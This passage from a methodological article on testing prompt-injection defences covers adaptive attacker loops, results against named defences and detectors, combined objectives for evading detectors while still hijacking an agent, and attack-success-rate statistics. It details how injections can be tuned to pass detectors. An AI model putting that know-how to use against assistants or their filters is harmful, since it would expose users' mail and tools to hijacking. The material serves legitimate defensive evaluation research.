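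Each attacker trained on 100 user tasks and made about 19,200 attempts. Shah and colleagues then tested it on 108 new tasks, with eight fresh injections for each, and counted a task as broken if any of the eight worked. The attackers broke almost every task on undefended models. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they broke 37.0% of tasks with activation consistency training and 57.4% with the rival method. A static test had ranked the two defences the other way round, with attack success rates of 29.6% for activation consistency training and 4.4% for the rival method. The static and adaptive tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the reversal.

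There are several reasons to run an attacker like this locally:

- **Cost:** Five models in three versions each, at 19,200 attempts apiece, makes 288,000 attempts. Each one needs text from the attacker and a response from the target, so fees for a hosted model would add up quickly.
- **Repeatability:** Other researchers can load the same weights years later. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time.
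- **Containment:** The injections that work stay on the evaluator's machines until the evaluator decides what to publish.
- **Access to the weights:** Reinforcement learning has to change the attacker's weights, and providers rarely let customers do that with a method of their own.
- **No refusals:** A hosted model may decline to write attacks, and its provider may close the account of a customer who keeps asking.

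Refusals are not always a problem. *AutoDojo* used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hosted model, as its main attacker, and Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for one of the IterInject experiments. Nasr and colleagues avoided refusals by training a closed model that had no safety training, but few outside evaluators could get such a model.

A local attacker may be weaker. *AutoDojo* compared its loop with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs against the target. Two of the four, including PISmith, train small open models by reinforcement learning. Against PIGuard, the best of the four reached 18.1%, while *AutoDojo* reached 28.0%. The earlier attacks normally use more runs than this comparison allowed. With their full published training, the two trained attackers improved on nearly every defence, PISmith by a lot, but *AutoDojo* remained the strongest attack on eight defences.

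Open weights are probably not the main cause of that gap. When *AutoDojo* replaced Gemini with two models from DeepSeek, a company that publishes its models' weights, the success rate against PIGuard fell by two or three points, to 26.2% with one and 24.9% with the other. The small trained attackers differ from these models in both size and method, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

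The attacker that Shah and colleagues trained sees four examples at a time from a pool of 16 handwritten injections, and handwritten injections already succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets. Training probably kept the attacker close to those patterns, so a defence that resists it may still fail against quite different attacks. Shah and colleagues also chose how long to train based on when the reward levelled off on undefended models. Defended models are harder to attack, so an attacker might need longer training against them, in which case the measured attack success rates for those models are too low.

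### Results against published defences

Nasr and colleagues used their loop on twelve defences and chose the version they thought most likely to succeed against each. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | Type | Version of the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Search | About 95% or higher |
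| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Four detectors | Detector | Search | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
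| MELON | Hidden check | Search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Static attacks succeed far less often than adaptive ones, even on the same benchmark. MetaSecAlign reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request.

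The twelve rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests followed each defence's original set-up where possible, so the tasks and models differ. Also, RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks. The figure for Data Sentinel instead measures how accurately the hijacked model did a classification task chosen by the attacker, and an undefended model did about as well.

The results also depend on the target model. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. The defence with the 81% rate probably did not help the attacker, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario, report that runs varied a great deal, and left some goals out of the calculation for that defence. They expect that a larger budget would raise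 the rates for GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a class of defences that plan all their tool calls from the user's request before reading any outside text, so an injection cannot add a call to the plan. They skipped these because the attack would fail by design in most of their chosen scenarios, and they point out that such systems can handle fewer kinds of task. Still, the finding that most of the twelve defences failed applies to defences that try to detect injections or make a model ignore them, and it is little evidence about limits enforced outside the model.

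*AutoDojo* tested ten defences, including several that set such limits, in 389 attack cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user request with an injected goal. PIGuard, which removes the sentences it flags before the agent reads them, is the clearest example of a misleading static test. On GPT-4o-mini, static attacks against it succeeded in 0.0% of cases and adaptive attacks in 28.0%, or about 109 of the 389. Adaptive attacks succeeded less often with other target models, at 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the static rate was zero for both.

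PIGuard achieved its low static rate while also removing a lot of harmless text. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro and no attack, the agent completed 89.5% of user tasks without the filter and 54.4% with it.

Attack success also depends on how fully the user specifies a request. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user left the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases, but static attacks on undefended agents showed a similar pattern.

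The defences that restrict what an agent may do held up much better in *AutoDojo*. With DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan made in advance, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. *AutoDojo* suggests that the adaptive attack succeeded more often because DRIFT relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. DRIFT also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points.

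IterInject, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as the attacker model, shows smaller gains over static attacks. On 510 AgentDojo cases with no defence, it succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47.8% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the static attacks. Against GLM-5.1 it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the static attacks and 18.2% for AgentVigil, an earlier adaptive method. With a defence that limits which tools the agent can use, all three attacks had the same 0.4% success rate against DeepSeek.

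### Why the winning candidate needs a fresh test

A loop that tries many candidates and keeps the best one will tend to overstate how good that candidate is. Suppose an attacker model writes four injections, A to D, and each of them really works 20% of the time. The evaluator tries each one ten times and gets these results:

| Candidate | True success rate | Successes in ten tries | Observed rate |
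|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| B | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| D | 20% | 2 | 20% |

The loop keeps B and records a success rate of 40%. But B is no better than the others and scored higher in its ten tries only by chance.

This isn't an unusually bad draw. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that one candidate succeeds at most *m* times in ten tries. If the tries are independent, the probability that all four candidates succeed at most *m* times is *F*(*m*)⁴, and the average number of successes for the best candidate is

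Σ [1 − *F*(*m*)⁴], summed over *m* from 0 to 9, ≈ 3.3

When every true rate is 20%, the best observed rate therefore averages about 33%. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the four will score 40% or higher, double its true rate.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tries per candidate. If all candidates are of the same quality, the best observed rate averages about 55% with 100 candidates and ten tries each, and about 24% with four candidates and 100 tries each. In the extreme case, a loop tries each candidate once and stops at the first success, so the successful candidate's observed rate is always 100%.

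One correctly graded success is still enough to show that some injection can get the assistant to print the word. The inflation matters when someone reports how often the winning injection works, or compares two defences after letting the attacker try more candidates against one than the other.

The evaluator can remove it by running the winner again unchanged and counting only the new tries. If B really works 20% of the time, 100 new tries should give about 20 successes. For two of the defences in *AutoDojo*, DRIFT and Progent, the published rates come from new runs, because the search had used a cheaper supporting model inside the defence. *AutoDojo* treats those rates as lower bounds, since the attacker had adapted to a slightly different system.

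Retrying the same goal doesn't show whether an attack structure works for other goals. The loop may have found wording that works for a request to print a word but would be useless for a request to forward mail. To check, the evaluator should test the winning structure, unrevised, on goals that weren't used in the search. If the attacker revises the structure for each new goal, the test measures the attacker's skill instead of how well the structure works across goals.

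Published tests differ in what they keep out of training. Shah and colleagues used new user tasks but always the same goal, making the response begin with "Hacked!", so their test doesn't show whether the attackers could pursue another goal. Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on thirteen datasets, twelve of them new to it. This test is harder, but it measures the trained attacker, because PISmith writes new injections for each case. Neither result shows how well a single fixed injection would work for a new goal.

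If a candidate won because the judge graded it wrongly, a fresh test with the same judge will probably repeat the mistake. In the attack on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues scored candidates by how probable the target word became in the model's response. The attacker found that repeating a string many times raised the score, because language models tend to continue a repetition, a tendency that has little to do with whether the defence works. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

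## Detectors as graders

An evaluator can use a detector in place of the assistant in the scoring step of the loop. The program sends each candidate email to the detector, and the attacker model earns a higher score when the detector assigns a higher probability that the email is ordinary. This is fast and takes little compute, since detectors can be small. Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, has a version with 86 million parameters, while the models behind most assistants have billions. The evaluator also doesn't need tools, a test mailbox or a judge to read the assistant's response.

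The drawback of using a detector to grade attacks is that the assistant never reads the email. The attacker model learns what one detector classifies as harmless, which may have little to do with what controls the assistant. An email with no injection, such as a note that lunch is at one o'clock, would get a perfect score. The attacker model can also raise its score by making a real injection so mild that the assistant no longer acts on it, and the detector's verdict won't show this.

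### Evasion, proxy success and both together

An evaluator who has both a detector and a target system can compute three scores:

- **Evasion alone** is the share of injections that the detector passes, whatever the assistant would do with them.
- **Proxy success alone** is the share that make the assistant print the set word with the detector switched off.
- **Joint success** is the share that pass the detector and also make the assistant print the word.

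An attacker facing a deployed system needs joint success, meaning that the same injection evades the detector and works. Separate scores for evasion and proxy success can't replace this measure. If five of ten injections pass the detector but do nothing, and the other five work but get flagged, evasion and proxy success are both 50%, but joint success is zero.

A detector's verdict can be almost unrelated to whether an injection works. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, placed about 210 injections in emails and tables, scored them with released detectors and then had small open models summarise the documents. With a 3-billion-parameter target, 43% of injections succeeded whether ProtectAI-v2 missed or caught them. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the success rates were 41% for missed injections and 45% for caught ones.

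A model can also recognise an injection and still obey it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of web pages in which most of the injections come from live websites. They asked fifteen models to carry out a user's task on these pages and, in a separate test, to say whether each page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page in the detection test. A system that checked every page first would have blocked those attacks. But without such a check, an evaluator can't count a flagged injection as a failed one.

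An injection may also pass a detector because its payload is harmless. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 22% of injections that inserted scams or misinformation, and 69% of those that only changed the form of the output, for example by having the model answer in another language. An attack structure that gets a harmless request past this detector might fail with a request to forward mail. The other two detectors showed a much smaller difference, and the harmful group had only 60 injections. A harmless payload such as "Hacked!" could instead make an injection easier to detect, if the detector has learned to associate that word with attacks.

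### The combined objective

To pursue both goals at once, an attacker can add them together with a weight. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use this form against jailbreak detectors, and it applies equally to injection:

*L* = (1 − λ) *L*₁ + λ *L*₂

The attacker is trained to minimize *L*. *L*₁ is small when the target gives the intended response, and *L*₂ is small when the detector classifies the text as ordinary. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only *L*₁ counts, to 1, where only *L*₂ counts and the email about lunch again gets a perfect score. Between these values, raising λ gives the attacker less control over the target but a better chance of passing the detector.

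Zhang and colleagues tried nine weights against their own detector, which follows a model's internal states from layer to layer. These are some of the results for one of their three attacks, on Llama-2 7B:

| λ | Jailbreak succeeded | Detector caught the prompt | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 80% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 81% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 29% | 15% |

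From the lowest weight to the highest, the detector's catch rate fell by 51 percentage points, but joint success rose by only three points because the jailbreaks worked much less often. The results in between were erratic, and at a weight of 0.3 the detector caught every prompt. With another of the three attacks, weights of 0.3 and above almost never produced a jailbreak. An evaluator who tries only one weight could therefore badly underestimate what the attacker can do.

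The evaluator also has to use the right score to choose the weight. When comparing detectors, Zhang and colleagues set out to pick the weight with the highest jailbreak success. Joint success would have been a better criterion, because a weight that produces many jailbreaks may also produce prompts that the detector catches.

A weighted sum has a further weakness if it simply adds up rates. Take three invented candidates, and give equal weight to how often each one works and how often it passes:

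| Candidate | Works | Passes | Weighted score | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email about lunch | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Blunt command | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Compromise | 40% | 50% | 0.45 | 20% |

The joint figure for the compromise is valid only if passing and working are independent. The compromise is the only candidate that could succeed against the full system, but it ranks last. No choice of weight would rank it first. One of the two useless candidates always scores at least 0.50, and the compromise scores less than that unless the weight on passing is 1, in which case the email about lunch scores 1.00.

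Using logarithms of the probabilities avoids this. If *p* is the probability that the injection works and *q* the probability that it passes, then with equal weights the loss is

*L* = −½ log *p* − ½ log *q* = −½ log(*pq*)

Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the product *pq*, and a candidate that completely fails at either goal gets an unlimited penalty. It makes sense to guide the search with a combined score and report joint success at the end, because nearly every candidate would score zero early in the search if the evaluator rewarded joint success directly.

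### What evasion costs the attacker

Biswas also ran a small attack that used evasion alone as its score. A language model wrote four new versions of each of 91 injections, and the program kept the version that the detector scored lowest. Biswas then tested whether the chosen versions still worked on the 3-billion-parameter target model.

| | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals the detector missed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
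| Rewrites the detector missed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Originals that worked on the target | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Rewrites that worked on the target | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Rewrites that passed and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

The rewrites chosen against Prompt-Guard-2 almost always evaded it, but their success rate on the target was only 0.154, compared with 0.385 for the originals. The rewrites chosen against ProtectAI-v2 had a success rate of 0.198.

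The attacker would probably have done better using the original injections unchanged. Multiplying the originals' success rate by the share each detector missed gives an estimated joint success rate (the injection passes the detector and works) of about 23% against Prompt-Guard-2 and 25% against ProtectAI-v2, both higher than the rewrites achieved. Biswas measured joint success directly on the full set of about 210 originals and got similar results, 23% and 29%. The paper concludes that an attacker can turn roughly one injection in six into a working exploit that the detector passes, but some of those injections would have passed and worked without rewriting.

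Evading detection reduced attack success more for some payloads than for others. Instructions to replace words with emoji worked in all 13 originals, and 69% of the rewrites chosen against ProtectAI-v2 both passed the detector and worked. For three of the seven kinds of payload, no rewrite did both. These figures are rough, with 13 injections of each kind, but they suggest that an evaluator who picks an easy proxy will underestimate how much avoiding detection reduces an attack's success.

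Rewriting pays off when the detector is good at catching the originals. Imagine a detector that misses only 10% of the originals and 95% of the rewrites, and use the success rates that Biswas found for the originals and for the rewrites chosen against Prompt-Guard-2:

- Originals: 0.385 × 0.10 ≈ 0.04
- Rewrites: 0.154 × 0.95 ≈ 0.15

End-to-end success almost quadruples, although each rewrite is much less likely to work once the assistant reads it. Rewriting helps the attacker if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the success rate falls. Here the success rate falls by a factor of 2.5, so rewriting can't raise end-to-end success against a detector that already misses more than 40% of the originals, such as Prompt-Guard-2, which missed 59%.

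Multiplying the two rates assumes that, within each set, the detector misses working injections at the same rate as ones that don't work. Biswas's results for the original injections roughly fit this assumption, but it could fail for another detector. The originals' joint success rate could be anywhere from zero, if the invented detector caught every one that worked, to 10%, if the 10% it missed all worked. For the rewrites, the range is 10.4% to 15.4%. So even in the worst case, the rewrites have a slightly higher joint success rate in this example. An evaluator with access to both the detector and the target can avoid the assumption by counting joint successes.

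### Attacks on complete systems with detectors

Nasr and colleagues scored joint success. Their search attack had to make an AgentDojo agent carry out the injected task with the detector in place. After each attempt, the program told the attacker the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text, along with how the agent had responded. Their headline rates, above 90% for three detectors and 71% for PIGuard, are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model. The detailed results, which include Google's Model Armor, are:

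| Detector | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced even the static attack. PIGuard stopped it completely, so its result shows the effect of adaptation most clearly. With the other three target models, the search succeeded against PIGuard in 49% to 64% of scenarios. The detectors slowed the attacker down, but successful searches typically took only a few dozen queries.

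Biswas also attacked two of these detectors, with joint success of only 15% to 17%. The two tests used different targets and payloads, and they counted success differently. Biswas tried one rewrite per injection, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only one to succeed. Their attacker also saw how the agent responded, so it could reject a candidate that had become harmless. A longer search with both kinds of feedback can probably recover most of the effectiveness that a crude rewrite loses.

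An attacker that sees a detector's scores can also do worse, as in *AutoDojo*, because it has to balance carrying out the attack against evading the detector, even if no one has specified how much each goal counts.

### PromptArmor and a weak adaptive attack

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) reports much better results for a detector. It prompts an ordinary language model to say whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. A program then deletes the matching words and gives the agent the rest. With GPT-4.1 as the detector for AgentDojo agents, the success rate of static attacks fell from 54.5% to zero, even though a goal counted as achieved if any of four attacks worked.

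Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an adaptive attacker called AgentVigil, a fuzzer that varies attack templates and uses their success rates to decide what to try next. A template is reusable wording into which a program inserts each goal. They ran the fuzzer against the protected agents and kept the five most successful templates. Attacks using those templates succeeded only 0.34% of the time.

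That figure depends on how strong the attack was. The fuzzer works when there is no defence, since the templates it developed on unprotected agents succeeded 70.5% of the time there. But the templates it developed against PromptArmor succeeded only 37.0% of the time on unprotected agents, so they were about half as effective even when PromptArmor wasn't there to remove anything.

Along with this loss of control over the agent, the templates developed against PromptArmor seem to have become worse at avoiding detection. PromptArmor missed 2.3% of the texts made from them, compared with 4.9% of those made from templates developed without it. The fuzzer's changes therefore apparently reduced control over the agent without improving evasion.

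A lack of feedback may be the reason. AgentVigil scores templates by success rate and by how many tasks they succeed on, so when nearly every attempt fails, the templates all look equally bad. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a confidence score that could improve before any attack succeeded. They also tailored injections to each scenario, while AgentVigil's templates have to work across many. Shi and colleagues do not state a query budget, so a reader can't tell how long the fuzzer searched.

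PromptArmor may well be a strong defence. Its results improved with more capable models, and it performed far better on the static attacks than a small trained classifier. Shi and colleagues describe it as robust against strong adaptive attacks, but this experiment shows only that it resisted one fuzzer. Running the same fuzzer against PIGuard would be a useful check, because other attackers have already beaten that detector. If the fuzzer failed there too, its failure against PromptArmor would be very weak evidence of robustness.

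### Overfitting and held-out detectors

A loop that keeps the lowest-scoring of many candidates tends to exploit quirks of the detector that scored them. Rerunning the winner can expose a lucky success rate but not this problem, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time. The evaluator needs a held-out detector, one that played no part in the search.

The evaluator runs the search against detector A, saves the successful injections unchanged, and scores them with detectors B and C. The evaluator should also run them on the assistant to confirm that they still work. If 95% of these injections pass A but only 30% pass B, the attacker has mostly learned the peculiarities of A.

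Detectors can respond in opposite ways to the same change. Biswas added one short passage to each of about 210 malicious inputs and compared the share that each detector missed before and after:

| Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to act as a detector | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 55.7% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% |

An attacker scored only by the first detector would have kept the passage, and the other two detectors would then have caught most of its injections.

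A held-out detector is less useful if it resembles the one used in the search. ProtectAI-v2 and both sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 missed 69% to 97% of the injections that only changed the form of the output. Passing all three with such a payload would be weak evidence that the attacker had found a structure that detectors in general can't recognise. A detector with different training data and a different design would be a better choice.

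Whether overfitting to a detector matters depends on what the evaluator is measuring. If the aim is to measure how well a system with detector A resists an attacker who can query A, exploiting A's quirks is a legitimate attack. The evaluator needs held-out detectors when claiming that an attack would evade other detectors, or when the real attacker could not query the detector in use.

### False positives on ordinary text

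A detector that flags every email catches every injection. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary texts the detector flags by mistake. The evasion rate has the same problem, since it is the share of injections the detector misses.

BrowseSafe++ makes the comparison unusually clean, because each page with an injection has a twin that is the same page without it. Chen and colleagues report the false-positive rate and the overall accuracy on equal numbers of injected and clean pages, and from these it is possible to work out the detection rate. For pages in HTML, the approximate results are:

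| Detector | Injected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a slightly higher detection rate than GPT-6 Astra, but it also flags two thirds of clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on other pages from the same benchmark, which probably gives it an advantage over the general-purpose models. In the other two text formats they tested, it flagged 6% to 7% of clean pages.

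Even a moderate false-positive rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. If the office worker receives 1,000 emails and one contains an injection, a detector that flags 14% of ordinary text will flag about 140 harmless emails. False positives also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed in the AgentDojo tests of Nasr and colleagues. Without any attack, the agent completed 74% of user tasks with no detector and 39% with PIGuard, the detector that resisted their search best. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their limited robustness if retuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag more ordinary text.

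A detector's false-positive rate depends on what the evaluator counts as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues tested one jailbreak detector that flagged 4% of everyday prompts and 55% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. Shi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.56% for PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 on clean AgentDojo tool results. GPT-5.5, a newer model with a different detection prompt, flagged 19% to 21% of the clean web pages in BrowseSafe++. PromptArmor's rate might be much higher on pages like those, which are full of legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text.

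Biswas shows how much the results can depend on a detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a text. The study set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, that threshold was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the injections lowered their average score from 0.006 to 0.001, and this tiny change raised the miss rate from 59% to 99%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed at least 90 of the 91 original injections, so rewriting them could hardly have raised the miss rate.

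The same thresholds worked badly on documents. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the clean emails and tables, but only 35% of those containing a scam or misinformation. When Biswas raised its threshold until it flagged 1% of the clean documents, it missed 98% of these injections. An evaluator who reports an evasion rate should therefore also report how often clean copies of the same documents pass. Without that baseline, a 65% pass rate against this detector looks like successful evasion, even though clean documents passed less often, at 60%.

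## What attack success rate measures

An ASR of 71% could mean that 71 of 100 injected emails worked. It could also mean that an attacker with hundreds of tries at each of 100 goals achieved 71 of them, in which case any single email might be quite unlikely to work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often compare rates that measure different things, or that measure the same thing badly. Its examples are jailbreaks, but injection tests count successes the same way.

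### The quantity behind the percentage

ASR usually counts goals rather than individual attacks. Nasr and colleagues report both kinds of figure for a public competition in which people attacked AgentDojo agents. Participants beat every challenge, so the rate by challenge was 100%. The detailed results instead divide successful submissions by all submissions, so every failed attempt lowers the rate.

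Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. The trial records how many of its own patients survived, but doctors want to know the chances of future patients. In the same way, an evaluator tries some goals on the email assistant in order to learn how likely attacks of that kind are to succeed in general. To define that probability, the evaluator has to specify four things:

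- **The distribution of goals:** what attackers want, and how often they want it. Forwarding mail might be common and deleting a calendar entry rare.
- **The success criterion:** exactly what has to happen. The assistant might have to send the messages, or only try to.
- **The conditions of attack:** what the attacker can see and change, how many queries it may make, and how the target system is configured.
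- **The rule for combining attempts:** whether a goal counts as achieved after one success in one try, one success in a hundred, or something else.

Changing any of these changes what the rate measures, even if the system stays the same. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task. For their main results, they dropped that condition to match how they had scored their automated attacks.

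Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on the old one don't meet this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately estimate its own quantity. A rate can fail this requirement because the evaluator uses a list of goals in place of the full distribution and a judge in place of the true success criterion.

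The goals used to measure attack success rate (ASR) can be poor examples of harmful requests. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. A high ASR on such a list may show only that the models answer ordinary questions.

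A precise success criterion doesn't guarantee a useful rate either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Like the rule about the word "purple", this is exact but has little to do with safety. Injection tests that use benign proxies have a similar limitation. They can accurately measure how often emails make the assistant print "Hacked!" without measuring how often emails would make it do something harmful.

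### One try against 392

The same results can give several success rates. Suppose an attacker has three templates and tries each of them once on four goals:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Template B | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Template C | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Four of the twelve attempts succeeded (33%). The best single template achieved two of the four goals (50%). Three of the four goals had at least one template that worked (75%). According to Chouldechova and colleagues, published papers have used "Top-1" for both the second and the third kind of figure.

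The one-shot rate is the ASR when each goal gets one attempt. The at-least-once rate counts a goal as achieved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. To see how they are related, take one goal and suppose that every attempt at it succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

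1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 50 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison that measured attack success rate (ASR) differently for two jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues introduced one of them, Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for the standard gradient search, and concluded that their method was more effective. But for each request they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the one for the judge to grade. The gradient search ran for 500 steps and then got a single response. The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate of a single attempt. Chouldechova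 and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 suffixes produced during the gradient search.

Repeating a request many times can often succeed, even without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, counting a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried each unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had succeeded on 88% of requests to that model, and most of the others on less than 60%.

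The 0.83 needs some caution because Chouldechova and colleagues could not use the same judge as Chu and colleagues, and many of the requests were harmless to begin with. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to a very high 2.0, so a judge might have mistaken some garbled responses for compliance. Still, the result shows that an attack with *k* attempts needs a baseline with *k* attempts. In an injection test, that means sending the plain injected request as many times as the attacker model gets to try its refined versions.

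The number of attempts can also decide which of two attacks looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, Vicuna-7B, a science-fiction template called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. A method that rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses per request and the rewriting method only one such search. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting method's fell to 16%.

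That change equalised the number of responses, but it also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one. The method makes extra calls to the model to rewrite and check its requests, so the two attacks still used different amounts of computation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both points and claim only that the ranking depends on the set-up.

### Why the average rate is not enough

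The formula for the at-least-once rate applies to one goal. It is tempting to put the average one-shot rate for a whole test into it, but the answer is right only if every goal is equally hard. The following three invented systems all have an average one-shot rate of 2%:

| How success is spread across goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has *p* = 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
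| Half have *p* = 4%, half never succeed | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| One in fifty always succeeds, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first system is almost defenceless against an attacker who keeps trying. The third has one serious vulnerability, and repeated attempts don't help the attacker. A developer would respond to these systems very differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the one-shot rate.

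For a given average one-shot rate, the at-least-once rate is highest when all goals are equally hard, so putting the average into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives an upper limit on the at-least-once rate. This is because the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so raising *p* for some goals adds less than lowering it equally for others takes away. In the DeepInception results, a one-shot rate of 32% would give 85% over five attempts if all 50 requests were equally hard, but the measured rate was 66%. Some requests were probably much harder than others, although with only 50 requests part of the gap could be chance.

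The spread of difficulty can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all of them, but the at-least-once rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which added up over 49 attempts. The higher success rate that Huang and colleagues had attributed to the settings themselves came from combining random settings with many attempts.

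An evaluator who tries each goal only once can't detect any of this, because all three systems in the table would each be expected to give about two successes in 100 goals. The evaluator should try at least some goals repeatedly and publish the results for each goal.

If the evaluator has made *m* attempts at a goal and *c* of them succeeded, there is an exact formula for how a smaller number *n* of those attempts would have done. It gives the probability that *n* attempts drawn at random from the *m* include at least one success:

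1 − C(*m* − *c*, *n*) / C(*m*, *n*)

C(*m*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *m*. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, a random ten of them include at least one success 19.1% of the time. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the simpler formula gives 18.3%, which is slightly too low.

Predicting results for more attempts than the evaluator made is harder. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this by assuming that the success probabilities of different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The method fits the curve to a few attempts per goal and uses it to estimate the ASR for *N* attempts, which under this assumption is

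1 − B(*a*, *b* + *N*) / B(*a*, *b*)

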